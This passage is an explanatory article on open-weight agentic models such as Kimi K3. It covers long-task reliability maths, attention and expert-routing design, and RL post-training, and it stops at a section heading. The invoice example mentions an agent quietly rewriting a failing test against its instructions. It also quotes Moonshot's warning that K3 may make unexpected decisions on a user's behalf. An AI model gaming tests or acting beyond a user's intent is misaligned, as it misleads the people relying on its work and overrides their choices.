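# Open-weight frontier models and the competition between Chinese and Western labs on long agentic tasks

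## Open weights, agents and long tasks

An open-weight model is an AI model, usually a large language model, whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Since mid-2025, labs in China, and a smaller number in the United States and Europe, have published the weights of very large models designed to work as agents. An agent uses software tools, one step after another, until it finishes a job, which may take hours or days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the American companies with the strongest models, sell access to those models but do not publish their weights.

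The division between an open China and a closed America was always rough, since companies decide model by model whether to publish weights, and it is getting rougher. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* describes the two sides as moving towards each other. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, launched GLM-5.4 for paying subscribers in November 2026 and gave no date for releasing the weights. Nvidia and Microsoft now argue for open weights. Alibaba said in August 2026 that it would publish its flagship Qwen3.8-Max. Three months later, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, it launched a preview of the successor, Qwen4-Max, and announced no plan to open it. OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed but published the weights of gpt-oss, a family of language models, in August 2025.

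### What a download contains

A language model turns input text into output text through layers of arithmetic, and its weights (also called parameters) are the numbers used in that arithmetic. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot's Kimi page lists a storage format of four bits per weight, which makes the download roughly 1.4 terabytes. Nobody can read the weights as instructions, so anyone who wants the model to behave differently has to train it further, which is called fine-tuning.

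With a closed model, the user sends text to a server that the developer controls or authorises, and gets text back. The developer can filter requests, ban accounts, or swap the model for another one. DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, announced that from 14 September 2026 its paid service would route every request for the older V4-Pro model to the new V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026). Anyone with a copy of V4-Pro could keep using it, because DeepSeek had released the V4 weights. For the same reason, a developer can't withdraw copies from people it would rather not serve.

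The developer of a fully open-source model publishes the weights, the training code, and either the training data or a description of the data good enough for outsiders to build something equivalent. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does this with its OLMo models. The large Chinese models mostly fall well short of this standard, though their makers and the press often call them "open source"; People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that in AI the term mainly means open weights. Moonshot's release of Kimi K2, its first trillion-parameter model, is typical. The company published the weights of a base model, for researchers who want to do their own fine-tuning, and of a finished model for chat and agent work. The Kimi Team's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), explains the training methods in some detail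 but describes the 15.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text only in outline, as web text, code, mathematics and general knowledge. Outsiders can therefore run and modify K2 but cannot rebuild it or check what it learned from.

Although anyone may download open weights, licence conditions and hardware requirements can limit their use. The French company Mistral, for example, requires a separate commercial licence from anyone offering Mistral Large 4 to others as a service, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more linked AI chips. Many users therefore rent open-weight models from a hosting company, and their day-to-day experience is much like using a closed service.

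### One job, step by step

*Kimi K2* defines agentic intelligence as the ability to "autonomously perceive, plan, reason, and act within complex and dynamic environments".

Suppose a developer runs an online shop whose invoices sometimes come out a cent too low, and asks an agent to fix the problem without changing the existing tests. The harness, which is the software around the model, passes this instruction to the model along with a list of tools for opening files, editing files and running commands. The model can only produce text, so its first output is a short structured request to run the shop's tests. The harness runs them and adds the result to the model's input. One test failed because a total came to 59.96 instead of 59.97.

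The model next requests to open the file named in the failing test. The code there rounds each invoice line down before adding the lines up. The model requests an edit so that rounding happens once, at the end, and then requests another test run. The invoice test passes, but a refund test that used to pass now fails because the refund code relied on the old rounding. The agent could undo its edit, correct the refund code as well, or violate its instructions by quietly rewriting the refund test. Suppose it opens the refund code, corrects it and runs the tests again. Everything passes, the model writes a closing message with no tool request, and the harness stops.

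That took seven tool calls, and the developer never mentioned refunds in the instruction. Unlike a script, the agent had to choose each action based on the previous result. Every result also stayed in the model's input, so the model had more text to take into account at each step.

Longer jobs repeat the same cycle many more times. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* describes the cycle for research tasks as thinking, searching, browsing, thinking again and programming, and reports Moonshot's claim that the model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. Alibaba claims much more for Qwen3.8-Max. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* describes a demonstration in which the model worked on a command-line tool for 16 days. It added user requests to a task list, assigned them to itself, wrote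 the code, ran tests and revised, and had made 265 sets of changes to the code by 30 July 2026. Both accounts come from the companies selling the models, which choose their own demonstrations.

### Why length is hard

The simplest way to think about a long task is as a chain. Suppose a job has *n* steps, every step must succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of how the others went. Then:

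P(success) = pⁿ

At 300 steps, the top of Moonshot's range, an agent with 99% reliability per step completes about 5% of jobs, and one with 99.9% reliability completes about 74%. OhmyNews does the same calculation for a 20-step job, where an error rate of 15% per step leaves a success rate below 4% and an error rate of 5% leaves about 36%. Its commentary starts from a fall in the hallucination rate (how often a model invents things) that the Chinese company Tencent reported for its Hy4 model. The hallucination rate is a loose proxy for the error rate per step, since inventing a fact and failing a step are different events, but the arithmetic is right.

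The formula also gives the length of job that an agent completes half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln *p*. This comes to 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 steps at 99.9%, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible job ten times longer. On a test of separate questions, the same improvement would raise the score by less than one percentage point. This is one reason evaluators now measure agents by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability.

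Real agents depart from the formula, mostly because they can notice errors and repair them. In the invoice job the first edit broke the refunds. Under the chain formula that run had already failed, yet the tests exposed the damage and a few more steps put it right. Suppose an agent catches and repairs a share *r* of its errors. The probability that a step does lasting harm drops from (1 − *p*) to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), so:

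P(success) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

An agent that is 99% reliable per step and repairs nine in ten of its errors completes the 300-step job about 74% of the time, up from 5% without repairs. Making a tenth as many errors would give the same success rate without the extra steps that repairs take.

Some long jobs are not much like a chain of steps that must all succeed. In another of Alibaba's demonstrations, Qwen3.8-Max started with a working but bloated circuit design of 8,298 logic gates and reduced it to 678 over roughly 500 iterations. A bad attempt in a job like that need only waste time, provided the agent keeps its best design so far. With 99% reliability per iteration, the chain formula would put the chance of finishing below 1%, but that figure is a poor measure of the model because the formula doesn't fit this kind of job.

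Errors also cluster within runs. An agent that misreads the request at the start will get most of the later steps wrong, while one that reads it correctly may make no errors. For a given average reliability per step, this clustering produces more flawless runs than pⁿ predicts. In the extreme case, where 1% of runs go wrong at every step and the rest at none, the reliability per step and the success rate for the whole job are both 99%. The bad runs are harder to correct, though, because an agent that has misunderstood the job will check its work against the same misunderstanding.

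The size of *r* depends on whether anything in the environment exposes the error, and often nothing does. In its list of K3's limitations, Moonshot warns that the model may make "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf" when the user's intent is ambiguous, and no test fails when that happens. Moonshot also warns that output quality may become highly unstable if the harness does not return all of the model's earlier reasoning, so reliability per step depends on both the model and the harness. An agent can also get stuck checking and rechecking. *「GLM-5.4」発表* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Z.ai admits GLM-5.4 tends to repeat long stretches of reasoning. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database, cannot be undone. Programming is a favourable case because tests give quick feedback and old versions of the code are easy to restore, so results from programming may not carry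 over to work without those features.

### The main releases

Moonshot released Kimi K2 on 11 July 2025, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. Later models can be hard to date because labs may launch a model and publish its weights at different times. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its paid service on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. It trained the model further between those dates (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), so scores from the preview may not apply to the version people can download.

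Other developers release everything at once. Franzen (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that DeepSeek did so with V4.1-Flash, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports the same for Muse Spark Open. The date for Kimi K3 comes from *China Focus* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The details for LongCat-2.5, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, come from Techkoll's *Meituan släpper öppna vikter till LongCat-2.5, tränad på kinesiska chip* (2026), an article written by an AI system and reviewed by a human editor.

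LongCat-2.5 followed K3.1 Pro within two weeks. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* describes as the company's first open-weight model developed in-house. The Shanghai company MiniMax announced M4 two days later. Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* gives the model's size. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reports that MiniMax hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, after safety reviews.

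Nearly all these models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. They therefore have two parameter counts. The total is the number of parameters the operator must store, and the active count is the number used to process a given token. The context window is the most text the model can take into account at once. In the table, T stands for trillion, B for billion, K for thousand and M for million, and a dash marks a figure missing from that row's source.

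| Weights published | Model (developer) | Country | Total parameters | Active parameters | Context window, tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | China | 1.04T | 32B | 128K | *Kimi K2* |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | US | 117B | 5.1B | 128K | OpenAI's specification |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | China | 1T | 32B | 256K | The Decoder |
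| December 2025 | Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | US | about 30B | about 3B | 1M | Nvidia's specification |
| December 2025 | MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | China | 309B | 15B | 256K | Xiaomi's specification |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | China | 2.8T | – | 1M | Xinhua |
| Promised for August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | China | 2.4T | 95B | – | The Decoder |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek) | China | 552B | 8B for input, 16B for output | 1M | DeepSeek; Franzen |
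| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open (Meta) | US | 816B | 42B | 1M | Meta |
| 29 October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | France | about 1T | 52B | 1M | news.at |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | China | 2.8T | 104B | 1M | Metro Libre |
| Mid-November 2026 | LongCat-2.5 (Meituan) | China | 1.6T | about 48B | 1M | Techkoll |
| Pending; launched 23 November 2026 | GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | China | about 750B | – | 1M | Mynavi News |
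| 1 December 2026 | Ergo (Amazon) | US | 1.1T | 55B | 1M | Business Standard |
| Pending; launched 3 December 2026 | M4 (MiniMax) | China | 2.74T | 66B | 1M | Global Times |

These are selected models, and most of the families include others. Meta released a smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026, and Alibaba released the weights of the small Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December but kept its large Qwen4-Max closed. Z.ai did publish the weights of GLM-5.4's predecessor, GLM-5.3. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, as news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* explains, so K3 probably also has about 104 billion active parameters.

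Parameter counts are an imperfect guide to how much computation a model does. GLM-5.4 sends each token through 28 of its layers twice, which adds computation without adding parameters. DeepSeek's model uses half as many parameters to read text as to write it, which saves computation for agents because they read far more than they write.

The closed models used for comparison change just as fast. In July 2025, Moonshot compared K2 with Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A year later, K3's main rivals were Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as older reference points. K3.1 Pro's main rivals were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. In its launch post for Ergo, Amazon (2026) treats Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as the current closed generation and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the previous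 one.

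## How the model keeps a long task in memory

By the end of the invoice job, the model's input held the instruction, two source files and the output of three test runs, all of which it processed to write one closing message. Real coding sessions are much bigger. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows AI chips, recorded its own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its Kimi K3 primer gives medians of 65 turns per session and, per turn, 142,000 tokens of input and 444 tokens of output.

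The model processes that text with two kinds of layer. Attention layers let each token use information from the tokens before it, so the computation per token grows as the session gets longer. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, so their computation per token stays the same. Kimi K3 departs from the usual design in both kinds of layer, and Moonshot has published enough detail to show how.

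### What ordinary attention stores

An attention layer turns every token into three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To process token *t*, the layer multiplies its query with the key of every token up to *t*, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values:

o_t = Σ w_{t,i} v_i, where w_{t,i} = exp(q_t·k_i / √d) / Σ exp(q_t·k_j / √d)

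Both sums run over all tokens up to *t*, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. Each layer does this in parallel in many "heads", each with its own queries, keys and values.

Keys and values stay the same once the layer has computed them, so the server keeps them in memory, in what is called the KV cache or attention cache. The server can't drop any entry, because a later query may match any earlier key. Each head compares a new token's query with every key so far, which takes 1,000 comparisons at token 1,000 and a million at token 1,000,000. The total number of comparisons over a session therefore grows with the square of its length.

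The cache also saves work between turns. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a walk through K3's code and technical report, repeats Moonshot's example of a coding request with 400,000 tokens from earlier turns and 4,000 new ones. If the server still has the cache, it processes only the 4,000 new tokens. Otherwise it must process all 404,000. Moonshot claims in its Kimi K3 launch post that its own service finds more than 90% of coding input in the cache.

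K3 has 96 attention heads, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. At two bytes per number, ordinary attention would store 49,152 bytes per token in each layer. Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with DeepSeek-V2, instead stores a single vector of 576 numbers that all heads share, and rebuilds the keys and values from it. That takes 1,152 bytes, about 43 times less. K3's predecessor, Kimi K2.5, used MLA in all 61 of its layers, but the cache still grew with every token.

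### Sending tokens to experts

The feed-forward layers in K3 are mixtures of experts. An expert is a block of weights with no assigned subject. In every layer except the first, a small network called the router scores 896 experts for the current token and picks 16. Two shared experts also process every token. According to Moonshot's Kimi K3 technical report, 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters, or about 3.7%, are active for a given token. The next token may need a different 16 experts, so the operator has to keep every expert loaded.

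Kimi K3 uses only 16 of the 896 routed experts in each layer for any one token, or 1.8%, which is lower than the share of all its parameters in use. According to the layer sizes on SemiAnalysis's Kimi K3 page, each routed expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. Across 92 layers, the routed experts hold about 2.72 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model, but each token uses only about 49 billion of them. The other 55 billion active parameters are mostly in the attention layers and shared experts, which every token passes through.

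According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the K2 report, the Kimi team found that increasing the total number of experts lowered prediction error for a fixed amount of computation. K2 had 384 experts and used 8 at a time. K3 halves the vectors it sends to its routed experts, from 7,168 numbers to 3,584. SemiAnalysis points out that this lets K3 use 16 experts at a time with no more traffic between chips than K2 needed for 8.

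Routing can become unbalanced during training. An expert that receives many tokens early improves faster, scores higher and attracts still more tokens, while others receive none and stop learning. Uneven loads also waste time, because the experts sit on different chips and the busiest chip delays the rest. To address this, DeepSeek-V3 added a bias to each expert's score and adjusted it by a fixed step after every batch, down for busy experts and up for idle ones. With almost 900 experts, a fixed step tends either to overshoot or to take too long.

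K3 uses a method called Quantile Balancing, which computes the bias directly from the scores. Suppose eight tokens must each go to one of four experts, so a fair load is two tokens each, but expert A has the highest score for five. For each token, the method subtracts the highest score among the other experts from A's score. If the margins for those five tokens are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, a bias of −0.4 leaves exactly two above zero. In general, with *m* tokens, *n* experts and *k* picks per token, the fair load is q = mk/n, and the new bias is minus the (q + 1)-th largest margin. Moonshot applies the bias to the next batch and freezes it when training ends.

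K3 has another new component, Attention Residuals, which lets a layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier blocks of layers instead of receiving their plain sum. Moonshot claims that it makes training about 25% more efficient. Moonshot also estimates that changes to architecture, data and training methods together make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to train as K2, but that figure doesn't show how much each change contributed.

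### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention avoids a growing cache by leaving out the exponential and the division in the formula above. Each earlier value then counts in proportion to q_t·k_i, and simple algebra moves the query outside the sum:

Σ (q_t·k_i) v_iᵀ = q_tᵀ (Σ k_i v_iᵀ) = q_tᵀ S_t

In K3, S_t is a 128 by 128 matrix for each head. For each token, the layer adds the product k_i v_iᵀ to this matrix and can then discard the token's key and value. Memory and work per token are therefore the same at token ten as at token one million. However, the matrix contains only running totals, so if two keys are similar, a query for one also returns part of the other's value. At most 128 keys can avoid this overlap entirely, because each key has 128 dimensions.

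Sixty-nine of K3's 93 layers use a refinement called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which clears out old content as it adds new. For each token, the layer computes 128 retention rates (α_t), one per row of the matrix, and a write strength (β_t) between 0 and 1. It then updates the matrix in three steps.

Forget: S′ = Diag(α_t) S_{t−1}

Erase: S″ = S′ − β_t k_t (k_tᵀ S′)

Write: S_t = S″ + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

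Together these give the recurrence:

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) Diag(α_t) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Suppose the memory matrix has two rows, (5, 0) and (0, 7), so that the key (1, 0) returns (5, 0). A new token arrives with the key (1, 0), the value (2, 2), retention rates of 0.8 and 1, and a write strength of 0.5. Forgetting shrinks the top row to (4, 0). Erasing removes half of what the key now returns, leaving (2, 0). Writing adds half of the new value, making the row (3, 1). The bottom row is still (0, 7). With a write strength of 1, the new value would have completely replaced the old one, which an agent needs when, for example, a variable in a program changes.

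The retention rates depend on the token, so a row can keep its contents for a very long time or lose them within a few words. Older entries tend to be weaker, which gives the model some information about their order, so Moonshot could leave position information out of the MLA layers.

Moonshot tried KDA in a smaller model, Kimi Linear, which it released in October 2025. On three artificial memory tasks, including looking up the value paired with one of many keys, KDA did at least as well as Gated DeltaNet, an earlier method that uses a single retention rate for the whole matrix. The longest sequences in that comparison had 2,048 tokens, so the results are weak evidence of how KDA performs at a million tokens.

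Token-by-token updates are also inefficient on AI chips, which are fastest at multiplying large matrices. Moonshot's code instead updates the matrix once per block of 16 tokens, computing the effects of the tokens within each block together. This reduces a million sequential steps to 62,500 and gives the same result.

### Why 24 layers keep full attention

An agent may need the exact 40-character identifier of a code version it saw 600,000 tokens ago. By then KDA may have let the entry fade or mixed it with others. K3 therefore has an MLA layer after every three KDA layers and one more at the end. These 24 MLA layers can look up any earlier token.

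In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a general argument for this kind of hybrid. A model's output can contain no more information about the earlier text than its memory can hold, and a fixed-size memory holds at most the number of stored values times the bits in each. A long enough stream of unrelated facts must therefore exceed its capacity. They also trained small models on exact retrieval. A model with a memory of 64 numbers had an error rate of 99.4%, and adding one layer of full attention reduced it to zero. They acknowledge that the extra layer also added memory, so the two models were not compared on equal budgets.

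K3's KDA matrices have, in principle, plenty of room for the information in a million tokens. They take up about 217 megabytes even at two bytes per number, while a million tokens from K3's vocabulary of about 160,000 contain at most about 2.3 megabytes of information. The overflow argument therefore doesn't establish how much full attention K3 needs. That depends on how hard it is to retrieve one item cleanly when keys overlap and old entries fade, which only experiments can show. SemiAnalysis reports that in Moonshot's Kimi Linear tests, a ratio of three KDA layers to one MLA layer gave the best balance of quality and efficiency.

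### The memory sum

K3 accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens. Its 24 MLA layers each store 1,152 bytes per token, so a full window needs:

24 × 1,152 × 1,048,576 ≈ 29.0 billion bytes, or 29 GB

With MLA in all 93 layers, the same window would need about 112 GB. The KDA layers add a fixed amount of memory. Each layer has 96 matrices of 128 by 128 numbers, which take 3 MiB at two bytes per number (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes), plus about 0.2 MiB for small buffers that hold the last few tokens. The 69 KDA layers together take 222 MiB, or 232 MB.

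| Design | Growth per token | Fixed part | Total at 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention in 93 layers | 4.6 MB | none | 4.8 TB |
| MLA in 93 layers | 107 KB | none | 112 GB |
| K3: MLA in 24 layers, KDA in 69 | 28 KB | 0.23 GB | 29 GB |

The inputs match Moonshot's specifications. The Kimi K3 model card lists the 24 MLA layers, 69 KDA layers and 96 heads, and the configuration file gives the size of the MLA vector as 512 plus 64 numbers. Engineers who run the model report matching figures. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) gives about 27 KB per token for the MLA layers, which is 27,648 bytes if 1 KB is 1,024 bytes. SGLang, the open-source serving software described there, has its own estimate of 105 GB for the version with 93 MLA layers, which is the table's 112 GB expressed in binary units.

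The size of the fixed part is less certain. LMSYS reports about 54 MB on each of eight chips, or about 430 MB in total, which is consistent with storing the KDA matrices at four bytes per number rather than two. The difference is small next to 29 GB, but it matters more for short requests. The hybrid design uses more memory than MLA alone below about 2,900 tokens at two bytes per number, or about 5,700 at four.

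In practice the KDA part can grow as well. KDA overwrites its matrices, so a server can resume from an earlier point only if it saved a copy there. The MLA cache needs no such copies because it keeps an entry for each token. vLLM, another open-source serving program, saves a copy at the end of each prompt, where an agent's next turn usually picks up, and can save more at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens (vLLM, *Kimi K3 Is Here*, 2026). At that interval, a full window would need 32 copies, which would take about 7 GB at two bytes per number or 14 GB at four.

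### Reading only part of the past

Even with this design, 24 of K3's layers compare each new token with everything before it. Sparse attention reduces that work. *The Sparse Attention Landscape* (Zhang, 2026) traces two lines of research into handling long texts more efficiently, one that compresses the cache and one that computes with less of it. The sparse attention in DeepSeek-V3.2 belongs mainly to the second line. A small component called the indexer quickly scores every earlier token, and the full attention calculation then covers only the highest-scoring ones.

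This saves computation but little memory, because a token that the indexer skips now may score highly later and so must stay in the cache. In V3.2, the indexer also needs its own cache (vLLM, 2025). To save memory, DeepSeek stores most of each MLA vector at one byte per number, which cuts the main cache from 1,152 bytes per token per layer at full precision to 656.

KDA may degrade an old detail so much that the model can't recover it. Sparse attention keeps the exact entry in memory, but the model misses it if the indexer scores it too low.

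The indexer still has to scan the whole text, and that computation adds up over dozens of layers. In GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), each group of four layers shares one indexer. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports Z.ai's claim that sharing cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 when the text is a million tokens long.

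Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash uses a simpler design, in which most attention layers attend only to a short window of recent tokens and the rest attend to the full context. A windowed layer has perfect access to tokens inside its window and none to those outside, whereas a fixed-size memory like KDA's deteriorates gradually. According to SemiAnalysis, the later MiMo V3 uses a sparse design called HySparse, and DeepSeek V4 and MiniMax M3 each use their own form of sparse attention.

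Moonshot combined the two approaches in Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that Moonshot replaced some of K3's full-attention layers with "gated sparse attention" so that long contexts take fewer resources. The vLLM announcement for the model mentions MLA-style vectors stored at eight or four bits per number and separate index keys stored at four bits. If K3.1 Pro kept K3's 24 MLA-type layers and vector size, eight-bit storage would cut the 29 GB to about 14.5 GB, plus the space for the index keys.

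### Accepting a million tokens and using them

A model may overlook or confuse information in a text even when the text fits in its context window. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, it wrote that a million-token context is "easy to claim, but much harder to keep reliable" in real engineering work.

Moonshot's model card for K3 includes a useful comparison on BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for facts that are hard to find. Moonshot ran K3 at its maximum effort setting in July 2026. K3 scored 91.2 in the standard run, where the harness condensed the earlier text whenever it passed 300,000 tokens, and 90.4 when Moonshot let the text grow to the full million tokens. The card doesn't report the clearest test of memory, which would measure how often K3 retrieves hidden facts as they get farther back in the text.

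A model that handled long inputs poorly should have done clearly worse in the second run, so the small gap is encouraging. But Moonshot does not report how many searches went past 300,000 tokens. Shorter searches ran under the same conditions both times, so if most searches were that short, the comparison is weak evidence of how well the model uses the upper part of the window.

AA-LCR, a test from the outside evaluator Artificial Analysis, measures reasoning over very long inputs. The table below shows AA-LCR scores from the K3 model card alongside scores for SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks.

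| Model | AA-LCR | SWE-Marathon |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 74.7 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.3 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7 | 39.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3 | 13.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7 | 40.0 |

The AA-LCR scores are close, and the two open-weight models, K3 and GLM-5.2, both beat the two Claude models. Since each model has a single score, the test can't show whether accuracy falls as the input gets longer.

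The models rank quite differently in the SWE-Marathon column. GPT-5.5 almost ties with K3 on AA-LCR but completes a third as much of the programming work, and Opus 4.8, last on AA-LCR, comes second. The programming scores are less dependable, because Moonshot used a version of the tasks from 9 July 2026 that it had adapted to its own chips, ran K3 and the Claude models in the Claude Code harness and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, and copied GLM-5.2's score from Z.ai. Fable 5 also fell back to another model on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. Even so, only very large differences in set-up could produce a threefold gap between models that handle long texts about equally well. Such jobs probably require a long memory, but GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 evidently lacked something else.

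## How models are trained to work for hours

Models learn habits such as running the tests after an edit, or trying something else when a command fails, mostly in post-training, which follows pre-training on ordinary text. Ordinary text contains few examples of these habits because people publish finished code and reports, but seldom every command, error message and correction that led to them. A long memory lets the model refer back to everything that happened in a job, but it doesn't give the model these habits.

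To train models for long tasks, labs invent tools and tasks, collect demonstrations of agents completing the tasks, and train the model to imitate those demonstrations. Then they have the model attempt tasks itself, thousands at a time, while software scores the results. Moonshot has described this process for both Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, so readers can see how much changed in a year.

### Invented tools and invented customers

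For K2, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from the code-hosting site GitHub, all of which used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside services. According to *Kimi K2*, the company then generated over 20,000 synthetic tools, starting from broad fields such as financial trading and robot control and working down to particular applications. It produced thousands of distinct agents by combining tools with different standing instructions. Each agent received tasks ranging from simple to complex, each with a rubric that defined success and listed the tools a good solution would use.

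In most of the demonstrations, a language model played the customer, with its own personality and way of writing, and a simulator stood in for the real service. The simulator answered the agent's tool calls and kept track of their effects, so a flight cancelled early in the conversation stayed cancelled. It also produced some failures and odd cases on purpose. Another language model then compared each trajectory, the full record of one attempt, with the rubric. Moonshot kept only the trajectories that passed, which left tens of thousands of examples. K2 learned from them by supervised fine-tuning, in which it predicted the agent's next message just as it had earlier predicted ordinary text.

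A simulated tool can return something the real tool never would, and the model then learns to expect it. Moonshot acknowledges this weakness and used real sandboxes for programming tasks, which are isolated computers that actually run the code and its tests.

Imitation gives a model little practice at recovering from the mistakes it is prone to make, because other models produced the demonstrations. The model has to make those mistakes itself to practice recovering from them.

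### Scoring eight attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times. For the invoice job, eight copies of the model might each work in a separate sandbox. When they finish, a program runs the tests in each sandbox and gives that attempt a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

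"Better" here means better than the other attempts at the same task. In the best-known version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, an attempt with reward *r* gets an advantage of:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards in the group. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two successful attempts with a weight of 1.73 and lowers that of every token in the six failures with a weight of 0.58.

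If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from eight long jobs. The same is true if all eight succeed. Moonshot therefore measured how often the fine-tuned K2 could solve each mathematics and logic problem, and kept only the problems of moderate difficulty.

On long tasks, many groups of attempts contain no success. By the chain formula, an agent that is 99% reliable per step fails all eight attempts in 67% of groups on a 300-step job. On a 1,000-step job, only about one group of eight in 2,900 contains a success. Doubling the group to 16 attempts improves that to about one in 1,450, but it also doubles the compute per group.

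Even a successful attempt gives little information about which steps mattered, because under the formula above all the tokens in a trajectory share one advantage. If a failed attempt contains 200 sensible actions and one fatal one, the update discourages all 201. Sensible actions also appear in successful attempts, so the misplaced penalties average out, but only over many attempts. *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which Xiaomi released in September 2026, consisted of 30 training steps. Each step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts per task, for a total of about 750,000 trajectories, which averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens.

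### Where the algorithms differ

K2 learned from a different formula. For each attempt *y*, Moonshot minimised the square of:

r − mean − τ log(π_new(y) / π_old(y))

Here π_old is the probability the model assigned to the attempt when generating it, and π_new is the probability it assigns now. The expression is zero when the logarithm equals (r − mean)/τ, which sets a target for π_new/π_old for each attempt. With τ = 1 and two successes in eight attempts, the target would be for each success to become e^0.75 ≈ 2.1 times as likely as before and each failure about 0.78 times as likely. A larger τ would keep the model closer to its old behaviour. If all eight attempts fail, every target ratio is one, which means no change.

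Moonshot did not divide by the standard deviation, which gives rare successes less weight relative to common ones. With the division, a lone success in a group of eight gets +2.65, while each of four successes gets +1.00. Without it, they get +0.875 and +0.5. The extra weight from dividing helps if a rare success on a hard task came from a good idea, but hurts if it came from luck.

Many of the other differences concern timing. Moonshot trained K2 synchronously, with the same chips alternating between generating attempts and updating the weights. Xiaomi trained its newer models asynchronously, with some chips generating attempts while others updated the weights, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes asynchronous training, for a Korean model built for long agent tasks. Asynchronous training leaves fewer chips idle, but some attempts come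 from weights that are already out of date.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder still to train because slight differences in arithmetic between the program that generates the text and the program that trains on it can send a token to different experts. The two programs then assign the token different probabilities, which distorts the comparison between π_new and π_old. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which presents a training system for coding agents, deals with this by recording the routing decisions along with the tokens and their probabilities. The Chinese video company Kuaishou developed its own method, MCLA, to stabilise this kind of training (KwaiKAT Team, *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report*, 2026).

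### Fifty-one million sandboxes

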